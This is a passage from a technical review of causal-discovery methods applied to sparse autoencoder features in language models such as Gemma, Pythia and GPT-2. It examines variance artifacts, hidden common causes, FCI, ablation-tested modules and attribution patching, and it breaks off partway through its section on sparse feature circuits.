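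Allowing too few features to be active at once can also distort what the features represent. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders on artificial data with five known concepts, two of them active on average. One concept was correlated with the other four. When the autoencoder could use fewer than two features at a time, the features for those four concepts each absorbed part of the concept they were correlated with. Features that share a component like this will be correlated partly because of the autoencoder. An averaged prompt probably contains more than 13 concepts, so the same could have happened here.

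The regression can add false arrows because it has no intercept. TopK activations are never negative, so their averages are above zero, and a line forced through the origin will slope upwards even when two features are unrelated. Suppose X and Y fire independently, each with strength 1 on 20% of examples. Regressing Y on X with an intercept gives a slope of 0. Without one, the slope is the average of XY divided by the average of X², or 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. A strong enough sparsity penalty would delete this arrow, and subtracting each feature's average beforehand would prevent it.

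### Arrows that follow the variance

The features have no true order, so in methods that minimise squared error, variance often determines the direction of the arrows. In the first section's two-variable example, a change of units reversed the arrow. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that for any two variables, the better-fitting arrow always points from the one with lower variance to the one with higher variance. Without an intercept, the average square replaces the variance, so arrows will tend to run from weaker features to stronger ones.

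The rule works very well on simulated data, because each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise. Reisach and colleagues measured this with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 1 means sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means variance is uninformative. Common simulations averaged above 0.94, while a real dataset of protein measurements averaged 0.57. A baseline that sorted the variables by variance and then ran a sparse regression matched NOTEARS on the simulations.

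Like NOTEARS, DAGMA has trouble with standardised data. Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, tested 12 algorithms on data that broke their assumptions in eight ways. The table gives average structural Hamming distances for linear data on ten variables.

| Method | Assumptions hold | Hidden confounders | Cancelling paths | Equal variances |
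|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGMA | 1.2 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 17.9 |
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 18.0 |
| Sorting by variance | 11.2 | 17.6 | 12.4 | 30.7 |
| PC | 12.4 | 18.1 | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| Random graph | 25.6 | 27.9 | 26.1 | 26.7 |

DAGMA handled hidden confounders and cancelling paths much better than PC, but did worse than PC when every variable had the same variance. PC's distance did not change because PC uses correlations, which don't depend on units. The comparison slightly favors PC, since Yi and colleagues counted its undirected edges as correct. DAGMA's robustness in the middle columns is also less impressive than it looks, because those data kept their original scale, so the variances could still help DAGMA order the variables.

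DAGMA does more than sort, since it beats sorting by a wide margin in the first column. Its success there also has a sound basis in theory, because when every variable has noise of the same variance, the true graph has the smallest squared error. Yi and colleagues generated their basic data this way, but nothing suggests that autoencoder features meet this condition.

More recent tests also show this weakness, but to different degrees. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, found DAGMA competitive only on unstandardised data. In the time-series benchmark of *Composable Causality* (2026), sorting by variance reached an F1 score of 0.93 (1 is perfect), against 0.99 for a method related to NOTEARS. Standardising the benchmark data lowered the scores, but they stayed well above chance.

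Meherab and colleagues do not describe rescaling their features. They report that the graphs are stable across seeds, but a graph that follows the variances would also be stable as long as the same features stay strong. Two easy checks would be to compare the arrows with a list of the 64 features sorted by average square, and to learn the graph again after standardising the features.

### When variance gives the right order

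If features come from several layers, their scale may happen to give the correct order, because the norm of the residual stream grows as layers add to it. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 across the layers it analysed in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. These algorithms respond to squared scale, so a factor of 4.3 becomes about 18. An algorithm that points arrows towards higher variance would tend to point them from early layers to late ones, and so appear to have discovered the direction of computation.

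The residual stream grows with depth even in an untrained network. *Transforming Rank* (2026) examined GPT-2 Small and Medium before and after training and found this growth in both cases, although it was faster after training. Recovering the correct layer order is therefore not evidence that an algorithm has found learned structure.

Scale would not order every pair of features correctly. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream's length grows by about 11% per layer, or 23% when squared, and two features of the same layer can easily differ by more than that. Scale would help most with arrows between distant layers. The growth also may not be shared evenly among features. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the residual stream's variance after the third block, so the stream's length is a poor guide to the scale of a typical feature.

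The same study shows that variance is a poor guide to what a model uses. Keeping only the eight highest-variance directions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. So the high-variance features that a squared-error method favours may contribute little to the model's predictions.

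## Dependence graphs over Gemma features and the problem of hidden common causes

Two features in the same layer can't affect each other, so an arrow between them would be wrong in either direction. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, builds graphs for Google's Gemma language models with undirected edges, which don't imply a direction. Its features come from GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for these models. It measures them on text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and WMDP-bio, a dataset on hazardous biology.

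### Regressing each feature on its candidates

The method first uses each feature's support, the inputs on which it is active, to narrow down its possible neighbours. It then predicts each feature from its candidates with a lasso, the same kind of L1-penalised regression that CircuitLasso uses. A nonzero coefficient suggests an edge between the two features. The method repeats this on resampled data and keeps the edges that recur more often than expected by chance.

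The resulting graphs are sparse, stable under resampling and modular, with many edges inside groups of features and few between them. Many of the groups contain features with related meanings. Some of the structure appears in both datasets and some in only one.

An earlier version of the method covered one layer of Gemma 2 27B, with about 131,000 features. It chose candidates by correlation and kept an edge between two features only if each one's regression selected the other. It used 30 random samples of FineWeb text, each with a control that shuffled every feature's values separately.

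| Samples in which an edge appears | Edges found | Edges expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

Chance could explain 96% of the edges that appeared at least once, but only about 3% of those that appeared at least twice. The 302 edges that appeared every time connect 227 features. These features include a group for possessive pronouns and another for forms of "to be". Most of the smallest groups seem to be near-duplicates of a single feature.

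An edge that keeps recurring reflects a real regularity in the recordings, but we can't tell from the shuffled control what produces it. Shuffling destroys every relation between features, including those due to a hidden common cause, so edges produced by a hidden common cause pass the test as easily as any others.

The workshop paper reports that neither the similarity of decoder directions nor raw correlations explains its graphs well. The result about decoder directions is useful because features with overlapping directions partly measure the same thing, and a graph that merely reproduced this overlap would describe the autoencoder rather than Gemma. The result about correlations suggests that the regressions do more than pick out the strongest ones. The earlier version, though, included a pair in a regression only if the two features were correlated, so it would miss any dependence that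 appears only when other features are held fixed.

### What an undirected edge means

For Gaussian data, a zero in row j and column k of the precision matrix Θ, the inverse of the covariance matrix, means that variables j and k are independent given all the others (*Joint Precision Neural Networks*, 2026). When these regressions predict j from all the other variables without a penalty, the coefficient on k is −Θ_jk/Θ_jj, which is zero in the same cases. So an edge means that each variable still helps to predict the other when all the rest are known. Autoencoder features are far from Gaussian, so for them an edge only indicates linear dependence.

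An undirected edge is a weaker claim than an arrow because it doesn't predict what an intervention would do. The two features it joins need not affect each other. In the collider F → H ← G, for example, holding H fixed makes F and G dependent, so the undirected graph joins them.

Within one layer, every edge must come from something the features share or from the way the text was selected. Conditioning on other features can then create an edge between two features that share nothing. Suppose L1 and L2 are independent, unrecorded features of an earlier layer, and the recorded features are

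Y = L1 + noise, W = L1 + L2 + noise, Z = L2 + noise,

where L1, L2 and each independent noise term have variance 1. Y and Z have no common cause and are uncorrelated. Each has a correlation of 1/√6 with W, so their partial correlation given W is (0 − 1/6)/(1 − 1/6) = −0.2. A graph of plain correlations correctly leaves Y and Z unconnected, but a conditional-dependence graph joins them.

Conditioning on other features can also help with hidden common causes. If one hidden cause drives dozens of features, those features together nearly reveal its value, so holding most of them fixed removes most of the dependence between any two that remain.

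### What the features share

The input text is the most obvious common cause. The word "Paris" can activate a feature for cities and a feature for France, even if neither affects the other. Edges that appear only in the biology data may have the same explanation, because biology texts combine words that rarely appear together elsewhere.

Earlier tokens can also be hidden common causes. Attention heads carry information forward, so the word "French" can influence several features ten tokens later. An analyst who records features only at the later token will miss that influence.

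Features the analyst leaves out can also be hidden common causes, and which ones are left out depends partly on chance. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that many autoencoder features rarely reappear when training starts from a different random seed, although the unstable ones occupy similar regions of activation space across seeds. A common cause that has its own feature in one dictionary may therefore have none in another.

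Even with a complete dictionary, an autoencoder does not reconstruct activations perfectly. If x̂ is the reconstruction of x, the error is e = x − x̂, and later layers of the model receive e along with x̂. Suppose two later features respond linearly to the directions w_j and w_k. The error then contributes w_j · e to one and w_k · e to the other. If Σ_e is the covariance matrix of the error, these contributions have covariance w_jᵀ Σ_e w_k, which will rarely be zero.

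A wider autoencoder reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* describes evidence that the error levels off above zero as the dictionary grows, perhaps because activations have dense components that sparse features don't capture. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* offers a theoretical explanation for structure in the error, another reason not to treat it as independent noise. Attribution graphs, covered later, represent the error with separate nodes.

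Finally, one concept may be spread over several features. *A is for Absorption* describes how a feature for mathematics can split into features for algebra and geometry as the dictionary grows. A general feature may also fail to fire where it should because a more specific feature has absorbed it and fires instead. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that splitting also arises when a concept needs two or more dimensions, since each autoencoder feature has only one direction. In each case, holding one of the features fixed does not hold the concept fixed.

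### Counting a false edge

Let L be a feature for French text that is active on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens. Y and Z, features in two later layers, each fire on half of the tokens where L is active and on one in thirty of the others. Y has no effect on Z, and the two fire independently given whether L is active.

| Tokens | Number | Y fires | Z fires | Both fire | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
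| L active | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| L inactive | 9,000 | 300 | 300 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 800 | 260 | 64 |

An analyst who hasn't recorded L sees only the last row, where Y and Z fire together four times as often as they would if they were independent. Their correlation is 0.27, about 27 standard errors from zero, so the edge between them would pass both a resampling test and a comparison with shuffled data. Using layer order to direct the edge, the analyst would draw an arrow from Y to Z, even though setting Y to zero would leave Z unchanged.

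Recording part of L doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the autoencoder splits L into two features, each active on a different half of the French tokens, and the analyst records only one. On the 9,500 tokens where the recorded feature is inactive, Y and Z each fire 550 times. They fire together 135 times, compared with the 32 expected if they were independent.

### What FCI's marks mean

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) is the standard algorithm for data with hidden common causes. Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues (2012), in *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables*, illustrate the need for it with the same structure as Y, W and Z in the single-layer example. The only independence among those three features is between Y and Z when nothing is held fixed. PC therefore returns Y → W ← Z, although neither Y nor Z affects W. FCI returns Y o→ W ←o Z, where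 the circles mean that Y and Z may or may not be causes of W.

The main kinds of edge have the following meanings, provided that the selection of the data doesn't itself create dependence.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, perhaps through other variables |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, so they share a hidden cause |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A, but A may or may not cause B |
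| A o–o B | The independences settle neither end |

FCI begins like PC, by deleting edges and orienting colliders. But when causes are hidden, separating two variables may require conditioning on a variable that neighbours neither, which PC never does. FCI uses its provisional arrows to list candidates for such variables, then tests whether conditioning on subsets of them separates the pair. It then resets the edge marks, orients the colliders again and applies ten more orientation rules.

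This extra search is slow because a list of 30 candidates has about a billion subsets. Colombo and colleagues consider larger lists infeasible. Averin and colleagues say that, in the worst case, the amount of computation grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Colombo and colleagues propose a faster version, RFCI, which skips this search and may leave in some extra edges. Its causal marks are still correct with enough data, but the proof assumes faithfulness, Gaussian data and partial correlations that stay below a fixed limit less than 1, and features that are exact copies violate the last condition.

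### FCI on thousands of features

In the French example, FCI would return Y o–o Z if it had only those two features. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) describes a version of FCI that uses a known order of variables, and this version would return Y o→ Z. Both results are correct, but neither shows whether Y affects Z.

With thousands of features, FCI could easily give this answer for almost every pair. If each pair shares an unrecorded cause, no test separates any two features, so FCI deletes no edges. The collider rule never applies, because it needs two features without an edge between them. For 1,000 features, the output would be 499,500 edges, each with a circle on at least one end unless the analyst added further knowledge. For features in a single layer, the architecture already implies that every edge should be ↔, so FCI's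 marks would add no information.

The basic rule for finding a definite arrow A → B needs a third feature W. The edge between W and A must have an arrowhead at A, and W must become independent of B after conditioning on A, possibly along with other features. Layer order can supply the arrowhead. But the residual stream carries information from W past A to later layers, so W will often help predict B even when A is known.

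Causal discovery algorithms already run into difficulties in simulations with far less confounding. In *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery*, Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025) tested FCI and several newer versions of it on 1,000 samples of 100 recorded variables, with ten more variables hidden. Two of the newer versions, BOSS-FCI and FCIT, start from a score-based search.

| Algorithm | Arrowheads that are correct | Arrows A → B where A causes B | ↔ edges where a hidden variable directly causes both |
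|---|---|---|---|
| FCI | 65% | 82% | 4.4% |
| BOSS-FCI | 90% | 98% | 9.6% |
| FCIT | 99% | 93% | 0% |

The newer algorithms were good at finding causes, but none was good at identifying hidden ones, and Ramsey and colleagues advise caution about ↔ edges in large models. FCI makes errors partly because it runs many tests, and a single mistaken finding of independence deletes an edge. If it ran 100 unrelated tests on an edge, each with a 5% chance of missing a weak dependence, it would wrongly delete the edge 99% of the time.

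These simulations had one hidden variable for every ten recorded ones, while a graph of a few hundred features can leave out tens of thousands. The simulated variables also had independent noise. Before analyzing real data on forest fires, Ramsey and colleagues removed the indices that were exact functions of other variables. In a fully recorded network, that step would remove every feature after the input.

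### Less noise, but no less confounding

If an analyst recorded every feature, every token position and the reconstruction error, no common cause would be hidden, but independence tests would fail as they did in the three-feature network. Leaving out some variables makes the others appear noisy again, but the noise is correlated between features that depend on the same omitted variable.

Recording more features makes this noise smaller but not necessarily less correlated. Suppose an early layer has 1,000 independent features, each with variance 1. G and H are features in two later layers, and neither affects the other. Each is the sum of 100 early features, ten of which they share. The table shows what happens if the analyst records a representative share of the early features.

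| Early features recorded | Unexplained variance in G | Partial correlation of G and H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.1 |
| 900 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0/0 |

With 900 features recorded, G and H each depend on ten unrecorded features and share one of them, so their correlation is still one tenth. The false edge remains until every feature is recorded, at which point the test is undefined.

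The analyst could avoid both problems by recording only the ten shared features. G and H would each keep 90 independent sources of noise, and the false edge would disappear. But identifying those shared features is much of what the analyst wanted the algorithm to do. And a set of features that works for G and H may not work for other pairs.

### Modules found by correlation and tested by ablation

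Correlations can still suggest which features to test. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used correlations to find groups of features in Gemma 2 2B, then intervened on each group. A typical prompt gave the capitals of three countries and asked for the capital of China. They selected the five most active features in each layer at every token. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After removing features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected group as a module.

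The links are weak evidence of computation between features. If two features fire only on the word "China", their correlation across the prompt is exactly 1, even if each responds to the word independently. A module can still be useful even if the arrows inside it are wrong.

Deng and colleagues tested the modules by setting one to zero and amplifying another. They changed the concept (such as the country), the relation (such as capital or currency), or both. For example, turning off the China module and amplifying the Nigeria module should make the model answer "Abuja" when asked for China's capital. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

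| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The test questions were worded differently from the prompts used to find the modules, so the effects were not tied to one phrasing. Whole modules also worked better than single features. On country facts, using only the most influential feature for each concept and relation gave 83%, 83% and 75%. Most modules were fairly specific, but zeroing the verb modules lowered accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%.

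Ablation was essential for choosing the modules. Typically only two or three per prompt had a large effect on the output, and the automatically generated descriptions were unreliable. No module from the prompts about Spain, for example, had a description that mentioned Spain. Deng and colleagues selected and sometimes combined modules by hand, so the success rates apply to the chosen modules, not to every group that correlation produced.

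*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that autoencoders can separate concepts well by correlational measures, but that this separation does not predict whether steering one concept also changes the others. Two features without an edge in a dependence graph may therefore still be hard to manipulate separately.

In their interventions, Deng and colleagues replaced each layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which removes the reconstruction error as a hidden cause but also changes the model under study. They also measured effects on the model's output, not on other features. Testing an arrow inside the China module would require changing one feature and measuring the feature the arrow points to.

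## Ordering features by token position in Pythia

The features of one layer have no order of computation, but the tokens of a text are ordered, and whatever a language model computes at one token can affect only that token and later ones. Song, Sun and colleagues used this order in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) to direct arrows between features of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Their method learns the features and the arrows together, and they prove a theorem about when the data determine both.

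### A dictionary with arrows

Let x(t) be a layer's activation vector at token t, and let z(t) list the values of the features there. Song and colleagues assume that

x(t) = A z(t),

z(t) = B₁ z(t−1) + B₂ z(t−2) + … + B_L z(t−L) + M z(t) + ε(t).

The columns of A are feature directions, as in an autoencoder's decoder. The matrix B_τ contains the effects of features on those τ tokens later, and M contains the effects between features at the same token. The noise ε(t) has one term per feature, independent of the other terms and of the past. If the entry of B₅ from "appeals" to "affirmed" is 0.8, each unit of "appeals" raises "affirmed" by 0.8 five tokens later.

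Training fits an encoder, a decoder, B and M at once. Writing hats for estimates, the part of each feature that the arrows leave unexplained is

ε̂(t) = ẑ(t) − M̂ ẑ(t) − Σ_τ B̂_τ ẑ(t−τ),

and the loss is

Σ_t ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖² + α Σ_t ‖ε̂(t)‖₁ + β (Σ_τ ‖B̂_τ‖₁ + ‖M̂‖₁).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards small residuals, and the third rewards few arrows. M has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, which rules out loops. A TopK step also limits how many features are active at once.

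Song and colleagues use the second term to make the residuals independent, but it only measures their size. Two residuals that are always equal get the same penalty as two independent ones of the same typical size. Halving the encoder's output and doubling the decoder's weights also halves this term without changing the reconstruction.

### What independent noise can identify

A model is identifiable if only one set of parameters fits the data, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the features. The theorem partly establishes identifiability, in two steps.

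The first step predicts each activation vector from the earlier ones. Under the model, the remainder is Hε(t), where H = A(I − M)⁻¹ and I is the identity matrix. The second step separates the remainder into independent noise terms. Covariances alone determine H only up to a rotation, because rotating independent Gaussian terms of equal variance doesn't change their joint distribution. If at most one term is Gaussian, only one set of axes makes the terms independent, which determines H and the noise apart from the order and signs of the terms.

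But H is a product, and knowing a product doesn't reveal its factors. The theorem therefore allows the estimated A to be AS for any invertible matrix S, as long as B and M change to match. Suppose the true features are

F(t) = 0.8 F(t−1) + noise,

G(t) = 0.8 G(t−1) + 0.5 F(t) + noise.

If we replace G with K = G − 0.5F, the second equation becomes

K(t) = 0.8 K(t−1) + 0.4 F(t−1) + noise,

with the same noise as before. Both versions produce the same activations. In the first, F affects G at the same token, while in the second, F affects K one token later.

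To remove this ambiguity, Song and colleagues require every feature that affects others at the same token to have at least one target that no other feature affects. They argue that the sparsest M then corresponds to the right features. F and G meet this condition, but the version with K has no same-token arrows, so the sparsest M corresponds to the wrong features. The proof assumes that mixing features always adds nonzero entries, but here it removes one. The training penalty is also lower for the version with K, because its arrows have a total weight of 2.0 instead of 2.1.

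The argument does work if the true M is zero. M is zero within a single layer, where no feature feeds into another, but then there are no same-token arrows to find.

### Why the theorem changed

In the preprint, Song and colleagues had a stronger theorem, under which the data determine every feature up to order and scale. It relied on a result in *On the Identification of Temporal Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) that requires "sufficient variability". This roughly means that the shape of the distribution of the current features has to change in enough independent ways as earlier features change.

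In the conference version, Song and colleagues explain why a linear model can't meet this requirement. With n features and e same-token links, the proof needs n + e independent kinds of change, but a linear model provides at most n, one for each noise term. For example, three features linked in a chain require five kinds of change, and a linear model provides at most three. They therefore replaced the proof with the two-step argument, which suits linear models but leaves the features ambiguous.

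### The conditions in a transformer

Only the text is random in a forward pass, so the noise has to represent whatever the new token adds. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so once the preceding text is fixed, the next activation vector can take at most about 50,000 values. Sixteen independent noise terms would have 65,536 combinations even if each took only two values. At most 15 features could therefore have independent noise of their own, but the main examples come from a model with 3,072 features.

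The noise must also be uncorrelated from one token to the next. The main model includes only the previous 20 tokens, so a name introduced 100 tokens earlier can influence several successive residuals and make them correlated. When Song and colleagues tried lags of up to 100 tokens, they found further relations, such as one from "seek" to "opportunity". *Priors in Time*, by Lubana and colleagues, uses a different autoencoder that splits information into what is predictable from the context and what is new. They report that existing autoencoders do poorly at distinguishing slow-moving from fast-moving information.

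The theorem requires A to have full column rank, which is impossible if there are more features than activation dimensions. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, so the condition could hold for a version with 768 features but not for one with 3,072. The preprint argued that a larger dictionary can still be invertible when few features are active at once, but the new proof doesn't use that sparsity.

B_L, the matrix for the longest lag, must have full rank too. If any feature has no arrow from 20 tokens earlier, its row in B₂₀ is all zeros and the condition fails. The sparsity penalty makes such rows more likely.

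The proof also assumes that the activations at successive tokens have no exact linear relations among them. This may well hold in Pythia, because its layers are nonlinear and every new token adds variation. It fails for the features before the TopK step, because the encoder computes all 3,072 of them linearly from 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 are exact linear combinations of the others. Many different sets of same-token arrows can then fit equally well, as in the linear version of the three-feature network.

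The other two conditions, non-Gaussian noise and stability, are easier to meet. Sparse features are far from Gaussian, so their noise probably is too. Stability requires disturbances to fade over successive tokens, which is plausible because activations don't keep growing as a text gets longer.

The model also uses the same B at every position, whereas attention draws on different earlier tokens depending on their content. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may miss such interactions but defend it as a tractable starting point.

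### Recovery on simulated data

A method can still work when its theorem doesn't apply. In a simulation with three features, the fitted B and M closely matched the true ones, so training doesn't always produce the sparser alternative. Two of the features carried over from one step to the next at full strength, which violated the stability condition, but this didn't matter because each sequence had only two steps.

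Song and colleagues then simulated between 128 and 1,024 features, with 50 million samples at each size. The average correlation between the recovered features and the true ones was about 0.9. Handling a thousand features is an advance in scale, since IDOL, the nonlinear method of Li, Shen and colleagues, ran out of memory above 200 dimensions.

However, this correlation measures how well the method recovers features, not arrows. In the larger simulations, each feature included half of the previous feature's value at the same token. A method that missed all these arrows could learn each feature minus half of the previous one. If the remaining variation is independent and equally large for every feature, the correlation with the true features would still be √0.75, or about 0.87. A score of about 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that the method found the same-token arrows.

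The simulated data also followed the model's linear equations, with independent noise. The simulations therefore test whether training can find the answer when the assumptions mostly hold, which is easier than finding it in a transformer.

### Known patterns in legal, XML and email text

Song and colleagues chose patterns they already knew were in the text for a test on Pythia. Some legal documents begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED", XML files declare an encoding before certain tags, and forwarded emails have dashes before words such as "Subject". For each pattern, they found the two features that fired most on the relevant words but not in contrasting text. They then divided the weight of the arrow between those features by the standard deviation of all the weights in B.

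| Method | Legal | XML | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder plus regression | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Song and colleagues | 19.95 | 8.63 | 2.66 |

The features were selected by when they fired, not by the strength of the arrow, so the large score for legal text isn't just the result of picking the largest weight in the matrix.

But the score is also higher when a matrix is sparser. Suppose two methods both give the arrow a weight of 0.5. The score is 1 if the weights in the matrix have a standard deviation of 0.5, but 20 if a penalty shrinks most of them and brings the standard deviation down to 0.025. Song and colleagues describe no such penalty for the baseline regression, so the comparison may mostly reflect how sparse each matrix is. The baseline's score is also uncertain, because an appendix reports 20.02 for their method and 2.39 for the baseline without naming the type of text.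 Comparing the arrow's rank among all the arrows in each matrix would be fairer.

Even a perfect score would establish only that the method can find patterns in text, because the answer key consists of such patterns.

### Arrows in Pythia

Many of the arrows between tokens are easy to interpret. One runs from official words such as "senate" to verbs such as "deny", with a weight of 0.99. Another runs from nationalities such as "Japanese" to nouns such as "brands", with a weight of 0.81.

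Song and colleagues interpret the second arrow as a link between adjectives and the nouns they modify. They also report that its weights contribute consistently across the 20-token window. An adjective usually comes just before its noun, so a grammatical link should be strongest at the shortest lags. An effect spread over 20 tokens looks more like the result of a shared topic.

The same-token arrows are weaker. For example, one from months to full dates has a weight of 0.02. All eight same-token arrows in the paper's tables run from a higher-numbered feature to a lower-numbered one. But the model's equations allow only arrows from lower to higher numbers, because M is triangular, so the tables may list these pairs backwards. Either way, the direction depends on the numbers the features received in training, not on any order in which the layer computes them.

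Some features are also hard to label. Feature 2592 represents the location of a court in one example and "research", "magazine" or "module" in others. Song and colleagues caution that interpretations may vary between cases. An arrow that seems meaningful in one passage may therefore mean something different in another.

### From "appeals" to "affirmed"

The paper's main example is an arrow from feature 2579, for "appeals", to feature 1594, for "affirmed". This arrow could just reflect word order in legal prose. Appeals courts often affirm the decisions of lower courts, so the two words would occur in this order even if Pythia recognised each one separately. As with storms and floods in the first section, two concepts can be related without their features being connected in the network.

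It could also reflect Pythia's computation. The model might store information at "appeals" that attention later uses to predict "affirmed". Both explanations could be true, since learning common legal phrases helps a model predict text.

However, feature 2579 can't directly affect feature 1594 in the recorded data, because both are in the same layer. The arrow might still reflect information about "appeals" that lower layers carry forward to the later token. The recordings came from existing documents, so the features couldn't influence which word came next. If Pythia had been generating the text, the "appeals" feature could have led it to write "affirmed", and processing that word would then have activated feature 1594.

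To test whether Pythia uses the "appeals" feature, one could subtract that feature from the activation vector at the word "appeals", keep the text unchanged and rerun the higher layers. One could then measure the probability Pythia gives to "affirmed" just before the word appears, and the activation of a matching "affirmed" feature in a higher layer once it appears. Removing unrelated features of similar strength would provide a control.

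If only the probability fell, Pythia would be using "appeals" to predict the word "affirmed", while the "affirmed" feature would mostly be responding to the word itself. If the higher-layer "affirmed" feature also weakened, its computation would depend on the "appeals" feature. If neither changed, the simpler explanation would be that the two words are related in legal prose, though a backup route could still hide a dependency.

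Song and colleagues didn't run this test, and they report no interventions on Pythia to check the arrows. They did test whether the features captured concepts such as tense and gender, by comparing features for pairs of words such as "walk" and "walked", but that experiment didn't test the arrows between features. A later post, *Understanding Language Models 2* (Song, 2026), proposes a workflow that puts interventions last, after checking the features and learning the structure. It also cautions against reading the examples as a complete mechanistic explanation.

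Another check, on Pythia's embedding layer, would need only recordings. That layer comes before any attention, so each vector depends only on its own token, and any arrows between tokens must reflect patterns in the text. If the arrow from "appeals" to "affirmed" were equally strong there, it wouldn't be evidence of computation between the two tokens.

### Features that reappear after retraining

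Before testing an arrow, a researcher would want to know whether the features it links reappear when training is repeated. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) that circuits are suspect if their features change from one training run to the next. Earlier work found that two runs of a standard autoencoder that differ only in their random starting weights might share as few as 30% of their features.

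To measure consistency, they match the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then average the absolute cosine similarity of the matched directions. A value of 1 means the dictionaries are the same apart from the order, sign and scale of their features.

On activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features reached an average consistency of about 0.80 across three runs. This is encouraging, but Song, Muhamed and colleagues chose the settings that gave each type of autoencoder its highest consistency. Consistency also differed greatly between rare and common features, which the average doesn't show.

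| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated from 1 to 10 how closely the automatically generated descriptions of matched features agreed. The average rating was 8.28 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58 and 1.71 for the least similar pairs.

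A graph needs more consistency than a list of features, because each arrow depends on two features. About 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. If arrows joined features at random, both ends would have a match that close for only about 69% of arrows, and the arrows themselves would also have to reappear.

Consistent results can still be wrong, since two runs can make the same mistake. Accurate features can also differ between runs. In a simulation where the dictionary had twice as many features as the data, the learned features matched the true ones with a score of 0.95, but separate runs matched each other at only 0.77. Several learned features could represent the same true feature about equally well, and different runs ended up with different ones. An arrow could therefore move between near-duplicates from run to run even if the network's computation stayed the same.

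Repeated training would also directly test the arrows in the temporal model. If the data determined the model's features and arrows, runs that fit equally well would agree on both. Song, Sun and colleagues trained the model with three random seeds but do not report comparing the resulting features or arrows.

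## Sparse feature circuits: finding edges by patching

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) drew its arrows by estimating the effects of interventions, whereas the four methods described so far drew theirs without changing anything inside a model. The paper used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and mostly studied subject-verb agreement, which requires the model to continue "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are".

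### Patching one feature in one sentence

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in a single respect. Take "The teacher" as the clean input and "The teachers" as the patch input, and measure the model's preference for the plural verb:

m(x) = log P("are" | x) − log P("is" | x).

Suppose m is −2 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers", and an autoencoder feature for plural nouns has the value 0 on the first and 4 on the second. To patch this feature, we run the model on "The teacher" again, set the feature to 4 at the noun, keep the other features in that layer as they were, and let the later layers run on. If m rises to −0.5, the feature's indirect effect is 1.5. For any internal value a,

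IE(a) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean),

where "do" marks an intervention.

Marks and colleagues also add the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in as an extra node they can patch, so it is no longer a hidden common cause. The error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations.

### Estimating effects with gradients

Exact patching takes one forward pass per feature, and Pythia-70M has more than half a million autoencoder features at each token. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by treating m as a straight-line function of a:

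IE(a) ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean),

where ∇ₐm is the gradient of m with respect to a on the clean input. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives every gradient. If the gradient for the plural feature is 0.3, the estimate is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, a little below the true 1.5.

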